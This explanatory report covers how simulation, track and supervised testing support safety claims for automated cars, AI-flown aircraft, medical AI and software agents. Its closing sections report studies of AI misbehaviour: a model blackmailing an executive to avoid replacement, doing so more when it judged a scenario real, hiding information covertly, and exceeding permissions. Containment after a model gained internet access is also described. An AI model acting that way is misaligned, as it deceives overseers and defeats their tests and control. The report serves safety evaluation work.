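The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records twelve votes in favour of adopting the global regulation, including those of China, the EU and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

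The main requirements appear in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which outlines the draft of January 2026:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Auditors check how the company tracks failures and decides whether to release new software |
| Credible testing | The manufacturer justifies its trust in the simulator, the track tests and the road tests |
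| Safety case | The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | The manufacturer reports critical and other significant events after release |

The safety case covers the car and the particular software it runs. The company will keep changing that software after approval, so regulators also need the management system, which covers the company.

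UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of late changes to the global regulation, adds a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the simulator and the models and programs connected to it. In the example, the scope would be right turns on dry roads in daylight, and the limitations would include the uncertainty about the camera network.

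Assessors can also run their own tests, which the rules call confirmatory testing. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of these provisions, assessors may choose scenarios with the safety case's claims in mind, including scenarios at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. They may run the tests virtually, within the scope of the toolchain. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, they can find cases that the manufacturer overlooked, but any errors in the simulator's models will also affect their results. A physical test would be a better check on a claim that depends heavily on simulation.

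UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules also require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Under a proposed clarification listed by GlobalAutoRegs, this is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply it. The assessor must therefore judge whether the manufacturer's numbers are strict enough. The example's limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters works out to one per 500,000 miles. By Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one pedestrian-injury crash per 3 million miles, counting every kind of encounter. The limit might be acceptable for a trial with safety operators but would be far too lax for releasing the car without them.

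UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) presents the rules alongside explanations and examples, and covers frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible. Manufacturers and assessors have no agreed guidance yet, but the forum may adopt a revised version of the draft in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

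### Detailed credibility provisions in EU law

EU law already has detailed provisions on simulator credibility, in Regulation 2022/1426. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires a manufacturer to put its evidence about the simulator into a "simulation handbook". Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

- document the data it used to validate each model, and how it adjusted the model to fit measurements
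- justify why the permitted difference between simulated and real results is small enough for the purpose of the test
- estimate how errors in the inputs, the model settings and the model's structure affect the results
- store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its set-up
- show that the people who validate and use the simulator have suitable training

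If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer may have to add safety margins, like the 60 centimetres in the example. Models with random elements must also be able to repeat a run exactly. The simulator in the golf-cart tests had delays that varied from run to run, which would probably have made this difficult.

The amount of checking a model needs depends on what could go wrong. A model needs a full assessment if its errors could injure people and its results strongly influence the driving system, while other models may need none. The approval authority examines the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the complete simulator. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance for this assessment.

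### Why the rules rest on argument and audit

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the UN rules, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A fixed list of tests can miss some behaviour. In the physical tests in Regulation 2022/1426, pedestrian dummies stand still, cross at 5 km/h, walk along the lane or swerve within it, but no test covers a pedestrian who steps out, stops and then changes their mind. Regulators could add that test, but a manufacturer that knew the details could tune its software to them, and the list would still omit other behaviour. The EU deals with this partly by letting the authority choose the combinations of test values, such as speed and position. It also requires the manufacturer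 to show that the car is safe in untested conditions.

A single list would also suit some vehicles badly, since a parking system and a motorway truck face different dangers. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules when the US road safety regulator asked for comments. Associations of car and parts makers also praised the safety-case approach when the rules passed, saying it ensures high levels of safety and leaves room for innovation. These associations have a commercial interest in flexible rules, which the motor vehicle administrators have less reason to favour.

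A drawback of this approach is that two assessors can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the simulator is credible, whereas a track test with a fixed limit should give the same result whoever runs it. Countries seem to expect such disagreements, because in September 2026 they set up a workshop to help them apply the rules uniformly.

The rules also have gaps. According to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions match no requirement. An assessor could therefore follow all the instructions and still leave a requirement unchecked.

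Japan has raised a different problem with systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. Their decisions are hard to trace, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. This would weaken the pedestrian safety case in particular. Developers of a modular car can argue separately that it detects the pedestrian, predicts their movement and brakes in time. With a single model, they have fewer places to check these steps, so they have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

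*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

### How the EU, China and the United States accept simulation evidence

The EU accepts simulation as supporting evidence, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. Simulation cannot replace the listed physical tests, so even a manufacturer with an excellent simulator has to show that the real car brakes for a dummy. The authority has to conduct or witness at least the physical tests relevant to the vehicle.

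*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules but did not change the provisions on simulation. It added requirements and tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. For example, testers have to cover a sensor, and they have to place either the smallest person the system is designed to detect or a dummy of that size just past the top of a ramp.

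China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national rule is based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers in China will therefore probably also have to show that their simulators are credible. Her description doesn't make clear whether the additions are stricter about simulation, for instance by requiring more physical tests.

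The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote does not make it US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that use the regulation are expected to start adopting all or part of it, and to report it if they find they cannot. NHTSA also asked whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards.

A requirement to submit a convincing safety argument would fit poorly with US law. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency started work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. The law requires these to be stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies, but a manufacturer could not know in advance whether its argument would convince the regulator. A numerical limit on the difference between simulated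 and track results, like the limits that Euro NCAP uses, would fit better.

The agency is also planning voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on advanced testing methods. It is taking comments on the topics until at least July 2027. For now, US manufacturers are freer than European ones to decide how much to rely on simulation, but they can be less certain about what the regulator will eventually accept.

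### Questions an assessor should ask

An assessor usually sees evidence that the developers selected. These questions help to reveal what they left out:

| Question | Fault that it can expose |
|---|---|
| Which real tests did engineers use to adjust the simulator, and which to check it? | They tuned the simulator on the same cases that they used to validate it |
| How many relevant encounters did the test miles include? | The mileage is large but contains few difficult situations |
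| Which software version produced each result? | The developers are releasing a version that they have not tested |
| What happened to every failed run? | They dismissed real failures as simulator errors |
| Who chose the track cases, and when? | They avoided cases that the car might fail |
| Did every run stay within the simulator's limits? | They used a simulator checked in daylight for tests at night |
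| How many times did they run the whole series of tests? | They reported only the series that the car passed |
| What result would make the company stop? | Monitoring collects data but never changes a decision |

Tuning a simulator on its own validation cases makes it look more accurate than it is. Checking only right turns would have had the same effect for the small indoor car's simulator. The best check is for the assessor to choose a few new cases after the developers have finished tuning the simulator, and to ask for its predictions before the track runs begin.

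Mileage means little without a record of the situations the cars encountered. If hesitating pedestrians appear once every 50 miles in the city, a million city miles contain about 20,000 encounters, while a million motorway miles may contain none. In either case, a developer could truthfully report that its cars drove a million miles without hitting a pedestrian. A fleet record that combines several software versions needs the same scrutiny, because most of its miles may come from versions no longer in use.

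Test evidence depends on the version of the simulator as well as the version of the car's software. Suppose the developers ran the 30,000 simulations with version 6 of the driving software, did the track runs with version 7 and plan to release version 8. They would not have a complete safety case for any of the three versions. With enough computers, they could rerun the simulations overnight, but they would also have to repeat some track runs or explain why the changes could not affect the results. The EU approval certificate has to identify the driving system's software, so an assessor can compare it with the version named in the evidence.

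Failures that developers blame on the simulator deserve particular attention. Some are false alarms, such as a collision caused by a virtual pedestrian who jumps a metre forward. But suppose the car had failed 40 of the 30,000 runs, and the developers had deleted all 40 as simulator errors. If just four were real, the failure rate would be 1.3 in 10,000, which is above the limit in the top claim.

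When developers discard a failure as a simulator error, an assessor should ask for the cause of the error and for proof that the failure disappears when engineers correct only that cause. The same error may have produced false passes. If the simulator models wet roads too poorly for failures there to count, the developers cannot use passes on wet roads as evidence either.

Repeating a whole test series can mislead in a similar way. A car with a 30% chance of passing the series has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers have good reasons to repeat tests, for example after a repair, so the assessor needs the results of every attempt and a list of what changed between them.

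The last question in the table matters most after release. Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to report critical events, such as a collision that injures someone, without delay. They must also show each year that the cars perform on the road in a way that is consistent with the assessment before release. For the ten cars in the example, the simulator predicted that the gap to a hesitating pedestrian would almost never fall below 60 centimetres. If the gap falls below that three times in the first month, and the operator didn't cause it, at least one sub-claim is probably wrong. The developers should then stop the trial until they know which one.

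## Adapting the method to aircraft, medical AI and software agents

Developers of aircraft, medical AI and software agents face the same trade-off between realism and safety as car developers, and can use the same procedure to allocate their tests. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air when a test goes wrong, a dummy patient cannot develop a real illness, and a software agent may detect that its environment is artificial.

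| | Aircraft | Medical AI | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the simulator | Simulated flights | Past patient records and simulated patients | Imitation tools and accounts |
| In place of the track | A real aircraft in restricted airspace, often with virtual opponents | No real equivalent, though a silent trial on live patients comes closest | Copies of real services on isolated computers |
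| In place of the supervised road | Flights near other aircraft, with a safety pilot | Clinicians who see the AI's advice but make the decision | Real accounts, with a person who approves risky actions |
| Hardest to represent | Incomplete sensor data and opponents who try to deceive | How advice changes what clinicians and patients do | Surroundings that the model cannot tell from real use |

### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

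In August 2020, AI software flying a simulated F-16 fighter beat an experienced pilot in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. By December 2022, software from the same programme was flying a real F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft, the X-62A, is a two-seater that can imitate how other aircraft handle. Using it let DARPA skip a planned phase of flights with smaller aircraft and save a year or more.

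A specially trained pilot sat in the back seat and could switch off the AI at any time, which returned the jet to its normal controls. The person in the front seat loaded the AI software from a tablet, as Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes. The opponents in these first flights were virtual, so a bad manoeuvre could not cause a collision with them.

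Separate software also enforced flight limits, which testers could rely on without understanding the neural network. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the AI, stabilises the jet and hands control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded much of the aircraft in 2022 but did not change this system. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that because of this system, every test flight counted as low risk, or no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

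The arrangement also made it safe to change the AI quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights in the first half of December 2022, and engineers could swap one AI for another in minutes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights provide little evidence about the reliability of any one version. They provide better evidence that the safety arrangements can cope with frequent changes.

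In 2023, the AI flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, leaving a safety pilot little time to notice a mistake and act. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic limits did so.

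A later project tested whether an AI could dodge missiles. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the AI trained on billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Engineers recreated its behaviour in the simulator after flights and could correct and retest the software within hours. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* adds that the AI pulled just under 6 g, close to the aircraft's limit, without a pilot having to intervene. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer from simulation robust, but gives no measurements of how simulated and real flights differed.

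### What differed in the air

DARPA's programme manager said the December 2022 flights had shown "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major problems. He did not describe the differences, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them would have caused a system that passed in simulation to fail in flight.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example from another aircraft flown by a neural network. One of the network's inputs was originally the time since the start of each engagement. In flight, the network ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the elapsed time soon exceeded anything in its training and the network behaved unpredictably. The safety switch had created a reality gap, so testers who add such a switch need to simulate it too.

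The researchers had also varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30% during training, which made the network less sensitive to errors in the flight model. That precaution would not have helped with the clock, because nobody had considered that elapsed time could differ.

The simulation agreed with reality, but that did not mean the researchers understood the network. The network continuously swung the rudder from side to side in both simulated and real tests. One theory was that the movement helped it use camera images to judge distance. When the researchers gave the simulated aircraft a perfect camera, the error in the estimated position almost disappeared, but the swinging continued.

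Software that enforces limits can have a reality gap as well. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It keeps predicting whether an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the predicted margin shrinks, the program gradually takes over:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

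Here h is the predicted safety margin and β is a constant that determines how early the program steps in. The escape manoeuvre has a weight of 5% when βh is 3, 50% when it is 0.7, and 100% when it is zero.

Although the program can also supervise an AI, the researchers tested it with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace in all 14 test scenarios, but it bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The program limited g-forces by capping the command at 4 g. The measured force exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the cap slightly lower or using a better model.

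The largest gap may have been in the information the AI received. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's follow-up programme, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the AI pilots on the X-62A had received "perfect" information and had dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. Car tests that assume perfect perception make a similar simplification.

By then, the X-62A had already begun to close this gap. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the aircraft's AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, but does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be up to about 10% under the zero-failure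 rule.

DARPA (2026) has since started flying AI on standard F-16s fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. These aircraft have the same sensors as the rest of the fleet. Valpiani said the AI would begin with close-range dogfights, then fight single opponents at greater distances, and later fly in groups of two and four. The tests will also include electronic warfare, in which an opponent interferes with sensors and communications.

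### Combat aircraft with nobody on board

Because an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, testing it puts no pilot in the aircraft at risk, but no safety pilot can take over if something goes wrong. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs propose moving to real flight in steps. After fully simulated tests, engineers feed live data from other aircraft to the software while it runs on the ground. The uncrewed aircraft then flies for real while the pilots of the crewed aircraft sit in simulators. Finally, both fly for real, at first in separate airspace and then gradually closer together.

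The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters. In February 2026, one of them, the YFQ-44A, flew with AI software from two companies during a single flight, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026). Using one aircraft makes it easier to compare the two companies' software, provided the tasks are the same.

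In July, the YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* explains that the aircraft had first carried inert weapons so testers could check how it handled with the extra load. Testers then checked in a simulated environment that it carried out operators' commands precisely.

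The other jet, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed in May after a software fix.

This autopilot handles basic flying and is separate from the "AI pilot" that decides on manoeuvres, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports. Even flawless tests of the AI pilot alone would therefore have missed the fault. Tests have to include the conventional software that carries out the AI's decisions, and vary ordinary quantities such as the fuel load.

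### Silent trials on live patients

Developers of medical AI usually start with a retrospective test, in which they run the AI on records of past patients whose outcomes they know. This resembles replaying recorded drives to driving software, but the records may differ from the data available during care. For example, a blood result may be filed under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. The AI would then appear to recognise an illness earlier than it could have on the ward.

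In a silent trial, the AI processes patients' data in real time, but the clinicians treating those patients do not see its output, so its mistakes cannot affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The study measured the AI's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

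| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Retrospective | 0.90 |
| First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Two later silent datasets, after corrections | 0.85 to 0.91 |

The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images differed from those in the original data. A hospital that had relied on the retrospective test would have introduced an AI that performed no better than chance. The recovery in performance is convincing because the researchers checked the corrected model on separate groups of patients.

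A silent trial is still an open-loop test. Suppose an AI warns that 40 patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 25 of them recover after doctors who cannot see the warnings give them antibiotics. Some of those 25 warnings may have been false alarms, and others may have been correct about patients whom the antibiotics saved. The outcomes alone cannot show which were which. The trial also cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the warnings.

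Supervised use can show this, because clinicians see the advice and decide what to do. But they may trust it too much, like a safety operator who stops watching the road. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Developers therefore can't assume that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes. They can measure how often doctors miss them by including some wrong suggestions in a study with past scans, where nobody's treatment depends on the answer.

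### What simulated patients can support

Simulated patients are most useful when scientists understand the relevant part of the body well enough to describe it with equations. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator with 300 virtual patients who have type 1 diabetes. Developers can use it to test software that controls an insulin pump. The test is closed-loop because each dose changes the simulated blood sugar, which determines the next dose.

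In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such software, but not for human trials. Testers can use simulated patients to find out that a controller is dangerous, but not to show that it is safe in situations the equations leave out, such as an illness or a missed meal.

Conversations are harder to simulate. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using other sources of their choice.

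Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. A language model playing a patient will readily report the relevant symptoms it is given, while a real person may leave one out or misunderstand the medical AI's answer. Such tests can help developers find bad advice, but they are weak evidence that real patients will get good results.

### Isolated computers and imitation services

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as answering email or changing a database. Developers can test it on an isolated computer with invented files, accounts and passwords. If the agent deletes everything, they restore the computer to its starting state and run the test again.

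The simplest imitation tools report success without doing anything. When the agent sends a payment, for example, the tool confirms it but moves no money. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, used a language model to generate the tools' responses instead of programming each tool. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures found this way could really have happened. The other 31% were probably false alarms, so the method is better for finding problems than for estimating how often an agent fails.

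Copies of real services are more realistic. *WebArena* (2023) provides working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Software is easier to copy than a street, because the test can run the same program as the real service. The people who use the service and the records they build up over time are harder to reproduce. A real company has years of unfinished conversations in its mailbox, and staff who reply late, misunderstand requests or change their minds.

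The live internet is the most realistic environment, but an agent with access to it can affect other people's computers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began separating its riskier work from the internet after a security incident in 2026. The company also changed its network so that a break-in to one part would not automatically give access to others, and invested in using AI models to probe these boundaries.

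OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent making ten requests a second could make 350 in that time, so isolation is still needed even though the system can limit damage.

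Testing an agent offline is less realistic because the agent never encounters a website that has just changed or a stranger who replies to its message. It may also fail a task only because the saved copy of the web lacks a page it needs. Developers can reduce this problem by using larger, more recent copies, then study what remains in supervised use, where a person approves any action that would be hard to undo.

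### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car's neural network, which may react differently to simulated images, a language model can reason about whether it is being tested. If it behaves better when it concludes that it is, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and others from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two kinds apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised agent tests better than chat tests.

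Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and told it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

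Suppose the model believed that 80% of such scenarios were tests. The measured blackmail rate would be 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%. If the model believed that nearly all equivalent situations in real use were real, its blackmail rate there would be more than three times as high.

These two percentages do not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because runs that seemed more realistic to the model may have differed in other ways. Experiments that change the model's awareness are better evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But making the model more aware that it was being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased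 them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a similar experiment. The model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. It probably recognised tests more often than this, since it could do so without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, harmful behaviour increased in some tests.

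Developers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the private details replaced. They can also compare the agent's behaviour on matched tasks in the test environment and in supervised real use. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 of 1,000 test tasks but tries to do so in 12 of 1,000 matching real ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developers would then have to find out whether the agent recognised the tests or whether the copied service lacked some feature of the real one that leads the agent to exceed its permissions.
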